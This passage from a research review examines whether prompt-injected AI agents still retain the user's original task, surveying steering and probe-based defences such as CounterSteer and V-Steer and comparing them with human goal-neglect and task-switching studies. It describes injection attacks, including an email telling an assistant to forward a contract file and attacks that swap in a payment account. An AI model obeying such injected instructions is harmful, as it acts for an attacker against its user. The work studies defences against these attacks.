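Changing activations at random positions had no effect, so it is unlikely that just any disturbance would restore the user's task. However, the formula may have changed those tokens very little, because it acts only on states that score above the clean average, and there is no particular reason to expect a random token's state to point in the hijacked direction. A fairer control would make changes of equal size at the random and targeted positions.

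On Qwen, the pre-action edit stopped 51 attacks and caused none. Some of those 51 runs may well have finished the user's task, since the edit pushes towards states from runs that did. The reported utility of 95.8% doesn't show how many, because it comes from runs without an attack. Running AgentDojo's check for the user's task on the 51 transcripts would give that number.

As described earlier, the edit at layer 24 failed in most of the longest runs. The same edit worked much better at layer 20, where 38.6% of attacks in the longest runs succeeded. Editing at both layer 20 and layer 22 lowered the attack success rate across all runs to 27.1%. If the model can pick up the attacker's task again from text that a late edit hasn't affected, it can recover the user's request in the same way. It is therefore hard to attribute an edited agent's completion of the user's task to the pre-action vector.

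The directions also worked poorly outside the setting that produced them. One estimated from simple tool outputs cut the success rate of attacks in that setting from 85.2% to 15.4%, but had almost no effect on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. A direction estimated from Slack runs lowered attack success on Slack tasks from 34.6% to 21.2%, and one estimated from the office suite lowered it in that suite from 31.2% to 18.8%. When Yu and colleagues swapped similar directions between the two suites, attack success stayed close to where it started, at 32.2% and 30.5%.

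A direction that represented "go back to what the user asked" should work in both suites. These directions probably contain a lot of detail specific to one suite, such as the actions that attackers or users in Slack usually want. If so, the edit could be supplying part of the user's task, as a swap can.

### Steering towards the losing instruction

*Do Large Language Models Encode Instruction Overwrites?* steered models towards the original task along a single direction, taken from its probe that detects which task a model is carrying out. Under injection, steered models followed the original instruction more often, which is the right outcome to measure here, and the injected instruction overwrote it less often. The models largely kept their general ability to follow instructions. The probe also worked on other injected tasks, so the direction is less likely to contain one particular task.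 The result fits best with the original instruction remaining available, but it doesn't show where the model found it.

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B on four of their pairs of opposed constraints, where the system message and the user message openly conflict. They averaged four probe directions, one for each pair, and added the result at layer 12 while the model wrote. This raised compliance from 13.2% to 53.0%, as mentioned earlier. The count excludes broken replies, which the automatic checks can mistake for compliance. In one of their other settings, 98.3% of the output was repetition, and the checks still counted 27.6% of it as following the system message.

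The experiment ran each pair of conflicting requests both ways, swapping which came from the system and which from the user. When the system asked for plain English and the user asked for JSON (a structured data format), steered replies followed the system 85% of the time. When the requests were swapped, they almost never did. The steering vector seems to have simply made the model avoid JSON, whoever asked for it. Results for the pair about past and present tense were lopsided in the same way.

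For the other two pairs, steering worked whichever of the two constraints the system prompt set, and the model followed the system prompt more than 65% of the time. The same vector made the model open with "Hello" when the system prompt required "Hello", and with "Greetings" when it required "Greetings". The vector can't have specified the word, so the model must have got it from the instruction it usually didn't follow. This is some of the clearest evidence that an overridden instruction remains usable. However, it comes from one model and two simple constraints, and the edit was at layer 12 of 32, so the model could have reread the instruction in the many layers that followed.

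Following the system's constraint also didn't guarantee a good answer to the user's question. One user asked for ways to save money and wanted the answer in the past tense, while the system required the present tense. The steered model replied that the user would "not be able to find any practical ways to save money". The checker counted this as following the system's constraint because it looked only for past-tense verbs. In another case, the model began with "Hello" as required, said it couldn't engage in conversation, and then gave a shorter explanation of photosynthesis than it had without steering.

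The choice of direction matters too. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised compliance to only 15.6%. Similarly, in *CounterSteer*, one direction cleanly separated successful attacks from failed ones, but steering along it left the attack success rate at about 30%. Zeng found that vectors built from differences between types of conflict strengthened whichever instruction the model already seemed more likely to follow. Even random directions increased compliance. A rise in compliance therefore isn't enough to show that steering restored the right instruction, unless the experiment also reverses which instruction the model should follow.

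Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, changed the stored text instead of the state at the end of the prompt. Their method, V-Steer, finds the attention heads in which the user's instruction contributes more than the system's to the first word of the reply. In those heads, it rescales the stored value vectors:

$$o = \sum_t \alpha_t\, m_t\, v_t, \qquad m_t = \begin{cases} 1+\gamma_+ & \text{system's instruction} \\ 1-\gamma_- & \text{user's instruction} \\ 1 & \text{everything else} \end{cases}$$

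Here $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight on token $t$, $v_t$ is its value vector, and the two $\gamma$s set how much to strengthen one instruction and weaken the other. On one set of conflicts, the share of replies that followed the system instruction rose from 6.8% to 83.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 10.1% to 74.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. The best result was for Llama-3.1-70B, where the share rose from 4.9% to 92.0%.

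Making a value vector longer adds no information about which constraint the system instruction set. V-Steer therefore shows that the losing instruction's stored copy was intact and could determine the output once it had more weight relative to the competing instruction. This is direct evidence for accessibility but almost no evidence about the pre-action state, because the lengthened vectors remain available at every later token. Some of the gain may also come from weakening the user's instruction, which leaves the system's as the only clear one to follow.

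### Starting the model's reasoning for it

In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong and colleagues changed the activations indirectly, by adding words. Their defence checks each turn with the exposure probe. If the score passes 0.5, the software starts the model's reasoning with a short warning about injected tasks, and does the same for the next three turns.

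They tested it on eight settings that were especially hard to defend. The last two columns are for tasks without an attack:

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Utility before | Utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 2.9% | 65.6% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.7% | 3.2% | 50.7% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2% | 3.0% | 93.8% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% | 0.0% | 92.4% | 89.7% |
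| gpt-oss-20b | 44.0% | 7.0% | 70.6% | 66.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.9% | 0.0% | 91.4% | 91.8% |

These reductions in attack success are very large, but we can't tell from them whether Qwen3.5-27B then did what its users had asked, because a run counts as defended whether the agent does the task, refuses it or gives up.

Even good scores on the user's tasks would be hard to interpret here, because the added passage prompts the model to look for the original request. The passage's wording may also matter more than its position. A safety reminder attached to every tool result cut the attack success rate on Qwen3.5-27B to 0.1%, with almost the same utility. On Qwen3-8B, the same reminder left 18.2% of attacks successful, so starting that model's reasoning with the passage seems to add some protection.

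*CounterSteer* includes an independent version of this defence. On gpt-oss-20b, it cut successful attacks to 6.2% but reduced utility to 78.0% of the normal level when there was no attack. The added passage led the model to reread so much material that its context grew about tenfold. When an attacker had repeatedly rewritten the injection, the probe often detected it and the software added the warning, but the model still carried out the injected task.

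### An edit that gets more user tasks done

The clearest measurements of both tasks come from *CounterSteer*'s own defence. It compares episodes in which a model followed an embedded instruction with matched episodes in which it didn't, and takes the average difference as a direction $d$. While the model reads, the defence subtracts that direction from every token of tool output at a few layers, then rescales the vector to its original length:

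$$h' = \lVert h \rVert\, \frac{h - \alpha\sigma d}{\lVert h - \alpha\sigma d \rVert}$$

where $\sigma$ is how much states normally vary along $d$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The edit applies to clean and poisoned text alike, so it doesn't depend on detecting an attack. Before accepting a direction, the study also tries adding it. On Llama-3.1-8B, this raised attack success from 13.5% to 55.8%, which is good evidence that the direction affects whether the model obeys.

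The study treats refusals as a possible way to cheat, and rejects a setting if it makes the model fail to act more often than it does without an attack. It also measures how often the agent completes the user's task in attacked AgentDojo runs. These are results for gpt-oss-20b:

| Defence | Attack success | Utility under attack | Utility without an attack, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
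| None | 48.3% | 55.1% | 100% |
| *CounterSteer* | 9.1% | 71.6% | 90.6% |
| PromptGuard-2 filter | 20.5% | 31.1% | 100% |
| PIGuard filter | 1.1% | 10.6% | 58.2% |

PIGuard, a classifier that removes suspicious text, stops nearly all the attacks and would rank first if the defences were judged by attack success alone, but it leaves nearly all users without a result. PromptGuard-2 does no harm when there is no attack, but during an attack it deletes the whole poisoned message, including the legitimate information in it.

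*CounterSteer* raises utility under attack by 16.5 points. Apart from random variation between runs, this means the edit turned a failed user task into a completed one in at least about one in six cases. The attack success rate falls by more than twice as much. That difference would make sense if many hijacked runs were already completing the user's task, as earlier results suggest, though some runs where the edit stopped the attack may have failed the user's task for other reasons.

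So an internal edit can get more users what they asked for, but this one acts while the model is reading the tool output. By the time the model reaches the pre-action token, the injected text has already lost much of its effect and the hijacked state may never form, so we can't infer from the improvement what that state contains. Applying the edit only to runs in which the attacker's tool call was about to begin would test much more directly whether a hijacked model keeps the user's task.

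Some attacks also take effect too late for an edit to the prompt to stop them. *CounterSteer* describes one kind, called parameter manipulation, in which the agent uses the tool the user wanted but fills in a detail chosen by the attacker, such as the account that receives a payment. Probes on the prompt predicted these hijackings no better than chance (AUROC between 0.447 and 0.527), while probes at the point where the model wrote the detail scored between 0.824 and 0.903. The model typically quoted the injected sentence in its reasoning before it wrote the attacker's value, about 1,300 characters into its output.

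Steering every token as the model wrote it didn't help much. The attacker succeeded in 4 of 65 cases with this extra steering and 5 of 65 without it. An attacker who could try different wordings succeeded in 11 of 18 cases with it and 13 of 18 without it. In these runs, the agent is still following much of the user's task, since it is making the kind of call that the user asked for. Restoring the rest would mean correcting one value that the model has already copied into its own reasoning.

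## How do people hold or lose a goal when another competes with it?

People sometimes fail to act on an instruction that they understood and can still repeat. Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996) named this goal neglect in *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*. It looks a lot like what happens when a model recognises an injection and obeys it anyway. Psychologists have spent decades working out whether a goal that fails to guide behaviour is missing, inactive, suppressed or weaker than the competing goal.

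### Knowing a rule and not following it

Duncan, Emslie and colleagues devised a letter-reading task to catch the failure. *Inattention and task switching performance* describes a version that follows their procedure:

1. The screen shows "WATCH LEFT" or "WATCH RIGHT" for one second.
2. After another second, ten pairs of characters flash up in turn, with one character on each side of a central dot. The person reads aloud the letters on the named side and ignores any digits.
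3. A plus or minus sign appears in the centre for a fifth of a second. Plus means reading from the right for the rest of the trial, and minus means reading from the left.
4. Three more pairs follow.

A new pair arrives every 0.4 seconds, so the last three pairs take 1.2 seconds. Someone with goal neglect ignores the sign and keeps reading from the same side. The neglect is visible only on trials where the sign is an instruction to switch sides, because on the other trials a person who ignores it still answers correctly.

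*Binet's Error* notes that researchers also check that people understand and remember the rules, so they can exclude simple forgetting. *Inattention, Working Memory, and Goal Neglect in a Community Sample* reports that Duncan, Emslie and colleagues designed the task for patients with frontal lobe damage but also found neglect in ordinary volunteers. They linked this neglect to general intelligence, which they suggest largely reflects how the frontal lobes control behaviour.

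Neglect also depends on how much a person has been told to do. Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012) report in *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* that when rules are complex, some may fail to control behaviour even though people can often still recall them. The total complexity of the instructions matters, not how much the person has to do at any one moment. If agents were similar, an injection could make an agent more likely to neglect the user's task just by adding to its instructions. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it would be easy to vary the number of harmless extra instructions and see whether the agent does the user's task less well.

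A neglected rule is available for report but doesn't influence the output. It's less clear whether the rule was active when the sign appeared. A person who explains the plus sign correctly after the trial may have retrieved the rule from memory because someone asked. Likewise, an agent that writes the summary after the user says "And the summary?" may have retrieved that goal because of the question. Both responses show that the goal was recoverable, but not that it was active when the action went wrong.

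### Two answers to one word

In the Stroop task, people see a colour word printed in a different colour, such as GREEN in red ink, and have to name the ink colour. Reading is so well practised that "green" comes to mind first. People usually still say "red", but they take longer than they do for RED in red ink or a row of red Xs.

Miller and Cohen (2001), in *An Integrative Theory of Prefrontal Cortex Function*, explain how the weaker response can win. Their theory extends an earlier one, biased competition, in which pathways in the brain compete and the one with the most support controls behaviour. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, keeps a pattern of activity that represents the current goal. This pattern adds support to the pathway from the ink to the answer, but doesn't carry the answer.

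They illustrate this with a small simulated network. One pathway runs from the word to a response and a weaker one runs from the ink colour. Two control units, one for each pathway, can add activity to it. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers:

| Goal of naming the ink | Support for "green" | Support for "red" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | 3 | 2 | "green" |
| Active but weak | 3 | 2 + 0.5 | "green" |
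| Fully active | 3 | 2 + 2 | "red" |

The first two rows give the same wrong answer, although the goal is absent in the first (replacement) and present in the second (coexistence). A small push of 0.7 for "red" would distinguish them, because it corrects the answer only in the second row.

The responses in the network also inhibit each other, so the stronger one weakens the other. Miller and Cohen argue that inhibition comes from this local competition and that the prefrontal cortex doesn't need to suppress anything directly. If they're right, a response can be nearly inactive just because it lost. By the same reasoning, a weak trace of the user's task when a hijacked model acts wouldn't show that anything had erased the task.

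A goal has to stay active to have this effect. Miller and Cohen give the example of a visitor to England, who has to look right before crossing the road. The visitor may cross several streets correctly, then stop keeping this in mind and look left out of habit, despite still knowing which country they are in. A 2021 review of the prefrontal cortex's role in cognitive control describes a similar view, in which habitual responses take over when a goal is inactive or ineffective.

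But a goal that never gave way would also be a problem. Someone walking to work who sees a $20 bill on the pavement should stop and pick it up. Miller and Cohen note that damage to the prefrontal cortex causes both kinds of failure, with some patients sticking to an old rule and others following any distraction. A successful injection resembles the second kind. Miller and Cohen also leave open whether their mechanism can update one goal while preserving another, so that the person picks up the bill and still gets to work. Roughly the same question applies to the email assistant, which may or may not keep the user's task when it takes on the attacker's.

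### Detecting the conflict

Something also has to determine when a goal needs more support. Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001), in *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, propose that the brain measures conflict between responses and uses the result to adjust control. In their simulations, conflict is

$$-\sum_i \sum_j a_i a_j w_{ij}$$

where $a_i$ is the activity of response $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the connection between two responses, which is negative if they inhibit each other. With a connection of −1, and counting the pair once, activities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a conflict of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.09. If either response is completely inactive, the conflict is zero.

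When the word GREEN appears in red ink, the responses "green" and "red" both become active, conflict rises, and the monitor triggers more support for naming the ink. That should make the next mismatched word easier. People show this pattern, which *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls a signature of human cognitive control. They also show less Stroop interference when mismatched words are common than when they're rare.

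Botvinick and colleagues place the conflict monitor in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. In several brain-scanning studies, this area was more active for mismatched words than for matched ones. It was also more active when people had to reverse a well-practised rule, whether they responded with eye movements, button presses or speech. But it is active in many other tasks too, and Botvinick and colleagues treat conflict as only one of the events it responds to.

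The same measure would be useful in a hijacked model. A clear conflict signal between the summary and the call to the sending tool would be evidence against both replacement and strict merging. The absence of a signal would be less informative, because conflict is also low when both tasks are present but one is much stronger.

Researchers dispute what interference tests measure in people. *Interference scores have inadequate concurrent and convergent validity* (2020) argues that scores on three such tests, including a spatial version of the Stroop task, agree too little to reflect a single ability to inhibit responses. So a model's poor Stroop score wouldn't be good evidence of poor control in general, let alone of how it handles injections.

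### What happens to a task that someone sets aside

In the Stroop task, one legitimate goal competes with a habit. Task-switching experiments are closer to the situation of an agent with two instructions, because participants have agreed to do both tasks.

Rogers and Monsell, in *Costs of a Predictable Switch Between Simple Cognitive Tasks* (1995), showed people a letter and a digit together. People alternated every two trials between classifying the digit as odd or even and classifying the letter as a vowel or consonant. They were slower after each switch, even though they always knew it was coming. Giving them up to 0.6 seconds to prepare reduced the slowdown. With 1.2 seconds, a large slowdown remained, but only on the first trial of the new task. Rogers and Monsell concluded that part of the switch can't happen until a relevant stimulus appears. The slowdown was also larger when the display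 included a character that belonged to the other task.

Kiesel, Steinhauser and colleagues (2010), in *Control and Interference in Task Switching*, review the many experiments that followed. People show a switch cost even when they choose when to switch. They also slow down when a cue to continue the same task interrupts them (a restart cost), so an interruption can impair performance without introducing a rival goal.

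Part of the slowdown after switching tasks seems to come from the previous task. In 1994, Allport and colleagues had people alternate between reading Stroop words and naming their ink color. Switching back to reading slowed people more than switching to color naming, even though reading is easier. One explanation is that people have to suppress reading to name the ink color, and the suppression lingers. But the same result could come from lingering support for color naming, so it doesn't settle whether people suppressed the abandoned task.

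Mayr and Keele ran a better test in 2000, using three tasks. People were slower to do task A at the end of the sequence A, B, A than at the end of C, B, A. This suggests that they suppressed A when they moved on to B, because if A had just faded, it should have been easier to resume when they had done it more recently. Kiesel and colleagues treat this effect, and the greater slowdown when people switch back to the easier of two tasks, as signs that people inhibit tasks they have just left.

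These experiments involve responses that take about a second. For longer interruptions, Altmann and Trafton proposed in 2002 that a suspended goal gradually loses activation and that people need cues to bring it back. A half-written sentence on the screen may be enough to remind someone what they were doing.

Brain imaging gives some evidence that people can keep a second goal pending. Koechlin and Hyafil argued in 2007 that the frontmost part of the prefrontal cortex holds one task in reserve while a person does another, and has very little capacity for more. In 2010, Charron and Koechlin scanned people pursuing either one goal or two. When people pursued one goal, the inner surfaces of both frontal lobes tracked its reward. When they pursued two, the left side tracked the reward for one and the right side tracked the reward for the other. The two goals seem to coexist, although these signals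 track what each goal is worth and may not represent the goal itself.

A goal may not need continuous neural activity to survive. Watanabe, Duncan and colleagues describe cycles in which the activity representing a goal stops and later returns in the frontal and parietal cortex of monkeys solving problems. A recording made during a pause would make the goal look lost. Similarly, someone who probes a hijacked model only while it forwards the file could wrongly conclude that it has abandoned the user's task.

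### Giving the tests to language models

Models show much more Stroop interference than people do. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave 54 open-weight models a text version, with a written colour label in place of the ink. These are average accuracies:

| | Word and colour match | Word and colour conflict | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.6% | 92.5% | 5.1 points |
| Models | 92.6% | 55.5% | 37.1 points |

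On conflicting trials, the models answered with the word itself, which was the answer to the other task, 37.6% of the time. These answers made up about five in six of their errors, so confusion alone from an odd prompt doesn't explain the results. The gap was smaller in models with at least 27 billion parameters, and all but three of the 54 models answered without written reasoning, so current agents may do a lot better.

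Patel, Wang and Fan tested models on images of coloured words and varied the number of words in the list. When the words didn't match their colours, GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly with 5 words, 57% with 10 and 15% with 40, according to PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test* (2026). Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was stable up to 20 words but fell to 24% at 40. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 gave similar results.

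Patel and colleagues attribute the collapse to the models lacking the executive control that people have. The longer lists may also have made it harder for the models to keep their place or make out the words. An equally long list of coloured Xs would help separate these explanations, because it requires the same tracking but has no words to read.

In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given ten colour words in mismatched ink and no instructions. It identified the Stroop test and began listing the colours, but got only seven right. This is better described as recognising a kind of task without doing it well. It looks like goal neglect, but the model had no stated rule to neglect, because nobody had told it to name the ink.

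The wording of the question can create some of the interference. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) asked models "What color is the word in this image?", which could mean the ink or the colour that the word names. Other wordings changed the size of the interference but didn't eliminate it. An answer of "green" for GREEN in red ink may therefore reflect a different reading of the question rather than a failure of control.

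Sticking with an old rule is similarly hard to identify. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models on a text version of a card-sorting test. The model has to work out from feedback whether to sort by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning every 10 to 15 cards. People typically sort 70 to 80% of cards correctly and need about two trials to find a new rule. The models sorted 27 to 44% correctly, and 31 to 50% of their answers fitted the previous rule.

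The models' accuracy didn't rise as they got more feedback on a rule, so they may never have worked out the rule. If they didn't, the result isn't evidence that they kept following an old goal. The test also didn't let the models reason in writing, and it provides little evidence about an agent whose user has stated the task in plain words.

### Coding agents that return to unfinished work

Chang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Switch-SWE*, ran a more realistic test of whether agents can resume a task. They split each of 200 programming tasks from 19 Python projects into several requests. In one session, the agent received the requests for one task, A, in a row. In the other, it switched between A and four other unfinished tasks from the same project. For example, it might do the first part of A, start each of the other four, return to A for its second part, work on the others again, and then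 finish and submit A.

The requests for task A were the same in both sessions, and each task had its own folder, so the agent's earlier code was still there when it returned. Only the final code for task A counted. All seven agents did worse when they had to switch, with drops of 6 to 15 percentage points and an average of 11.5. Claude Opus 5, for example, fell from 53.5% to 41.5%.

The transcripts suggest two kinds of failure. In some cases, the agent mixed up the tasks. One agent, for example, planned to collect changes from several folders instead of submitting only the code for task A. In other cases, the agent dropped an earlier requirement of task A while working on a later one.

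Chang, Ma and colleagues then built a context manager for two of the agents. One part, the router, selects the history relevant to the current task. Another keeps a short record of each task's requirements and progress. These are the shares of tasks completed:

| Model | Uninterrupted | Switched | Switched, with router | Switched, with router and records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 46.5% | 31.5% | 42.5% | 47.0% |
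| GLM-5.3 | 49.0% | 43.0% | 46.5% | 48.5% |

The router recovered most of DeepSeek's loss without adding a written record of progress. This is consistent with the requirements still being available but the other tasks' history interfering. It doesn't prove that explanation, because the router also changed how the software condensed old text, so some of the gain could have come from keeping text that the agent would otherwise have lost. The agents also had a limited number of extra turns after running out of time, and a switched session had more work to use them on.

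Interruptions hurt more when they concerned a different part of the project (a gap of 14.9 points) than when they concerned nearby code (8.1 points). This contrasts with Rogers and Monsell's finding that people did worse when the display included material from the other task. Nearby work may have given the agents context they could reuse. But the two groups contained different tasks, so some other difference between the tasks could explain the result.

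### What a model can do that a person can't

A person doing the letter-reading task has to keep in mind what the plus sign means, whereas a model has the equivalent instruction in its context and can reread it at every token. A fairer comparison might be a person with the instructions on a card on the desk. If that person ignored the sign, we'd say they didn't look at the card, or looked and did something else. We wouldn't attribute the mistake to limited memory.

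A model that can reread its context doesn't always use it well, though. Coleman and colleagues gave Vicuna-13B a series of short stories with questions about each. Its accuracy fell from 100% when each story was alone in the context to about 75% with eight stories, according to *When Context Sticks* (2026). Summarising the earlier stories didn't help, but removing old ones did. *Unable to Forget* (2025) found that retrieval accuracy fell steadily to near zero as interfering material accumulated.

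Both people and models can fail to use an instruction that they could in principle recover, but the causes may be unrelated. Hou and colleagues give a good example from a memory test in which the task is to say whether the current letter matches the one two places back. Models, like people, responded wrongly more often to near misses than to ordinary mismatches. But the models also wrongly accepted 32.8% of ordinary mismatches, compared with 7.1% for people. Looking only at the difference between the two kinds of trial would have made the models seem much more human than they were.

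Research on people is therefore more useful as a source of experimental designs than as an explanation of hijacking. Two of those designs would transfer well to language models.

### Is an injection worse than an ordinary interruption?

Many hijacked agents fail to finish the user's task, but switching tasks also makes agents fail when no attacker is involved. *Switch-SWE* can't say how much of the harm comes from having a rival goal, because its comparison is with no interruption at all. *Multimodal Task Interference* (2026) uses a tighter control in its own setting. It compares a history from a different task with a history of the same task, and calculates the relative change in performance:

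$$100 \cdot \frac{E_{\text{switch}} - E_{\text{same}}}{E_{\text{same}}}$$

For the email assistant, the comparison would need several conditions. Suppose the user's task takes two steps, reading the supplier's email and then writing the summary, and something happens in between. The completion rates here are invented:

| Between the two steps | Summary completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% |
| The assistant reads harmless text as long as the injection | 92% |
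| The assistant forwards contracts.pdf because the user also asked for that | 84% |
| The assistant forwards contracts.pdf because the email told it to | 70% |

The summary score drops 25 points with the injection, but it also drops 11 points when the user asks for the forwarding. The remaining 14 points, a relative loss of about 17%, are a better measure of how much the injection harms the user's task.

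Comparing only the runs that an attacker managed to hijack would bias the result, since a model that has already lost track of its task may be easier to hijack. Researchers could avoid this by copying the forwarding step from a real hijacked run into every transcript in both conditions and letting the model continue from there. Psychologists can't do anything like this with people, but a transformer with the same weights and the same text is in the same state whether it wrote the step or received it.

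The injection should leave out any instruction to return to the user's task, because that would act as a cue. A large extra loss of the user's task could still mean either that the task stopped guiding the model or that the model mistook the injection for the user changing their mind.

### Is the user's task suppressed or outweighed?

Mayr and Keele's result suggests that people suppress a task when they switch to another. In Miller and Cohen's network, a goal can lose just because a competing goal has more support. A hijacked model could lose the user's task in either way, and we couldn't tell which from the action it chose.

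Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, shows how to look at the two sides of a competition separately. The prompts gave a familiar word a temporary meaning and asked for a related word. For example, one defined "doctor" as "forest", which made "forest" the right answer and "hospital" the tempting one. Wang measured the difference between the two answers' log probabilities and compared it with the difference for a prompt that redefined a more neutral word. The familiar word reduced the right answer's lead in all 11 models, often without changing which answer was more probable. In the "doctor" example, the lead in Gemma-2-2B-Instruct fell from about 16.6 to 8.0.

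Wang then patched activations from the neutral prompt into the conflicting one in five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. These prompts redefined words as their opposites. Patching three positions (the defined word, the right answer in the definition, and the word in the later question) restored 92 to 106% of the lost lead. When the activation for the right answer came from a different example, recovery fell in every case. The tempting answer still lost support, but the right answer lost much more than it did with the matching patch, so weakening the competitor wasn't enough.

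The same approach could be used when the email assistant is about to forward the file. Its scores before they become probabilities, called logits, might look like this invented example:

| | Write the summary | Forward the file | Open the calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean email | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Summary outweighed | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Summary suppressed | 2 | 4 | 0 |

In both attacked rows, forwarding is about seven times as likely as the summary. The rows differ in the summary's lead over the unrelated calendar action, which it keeps in one row and mostly loses in the other. This comparison is needed because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. Several unrelated actions would be better than one, in case the attack affects the calendar action too.

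Steering alone might not reveal the distinction. If an edit returned the forwarding score to 1, the assistant would write the summary in both cases, even though the summary would lead by 5 in one and by 1 in the other. As with probes, researchers would also need to compare the scores with those from a run in which the user asked for both jobs.

Sequences like Mayr and Keele's could show whether any suppression lasts. Half the users would first ask for a summary of the supplier's email, and half for a translation. After the assistant has forwarded the file, each user would ask for one of the two. If leaving a task suppresses it, the assistant should do worse on its original task than on the other, even though both use the same email and the original task has been requested twice.
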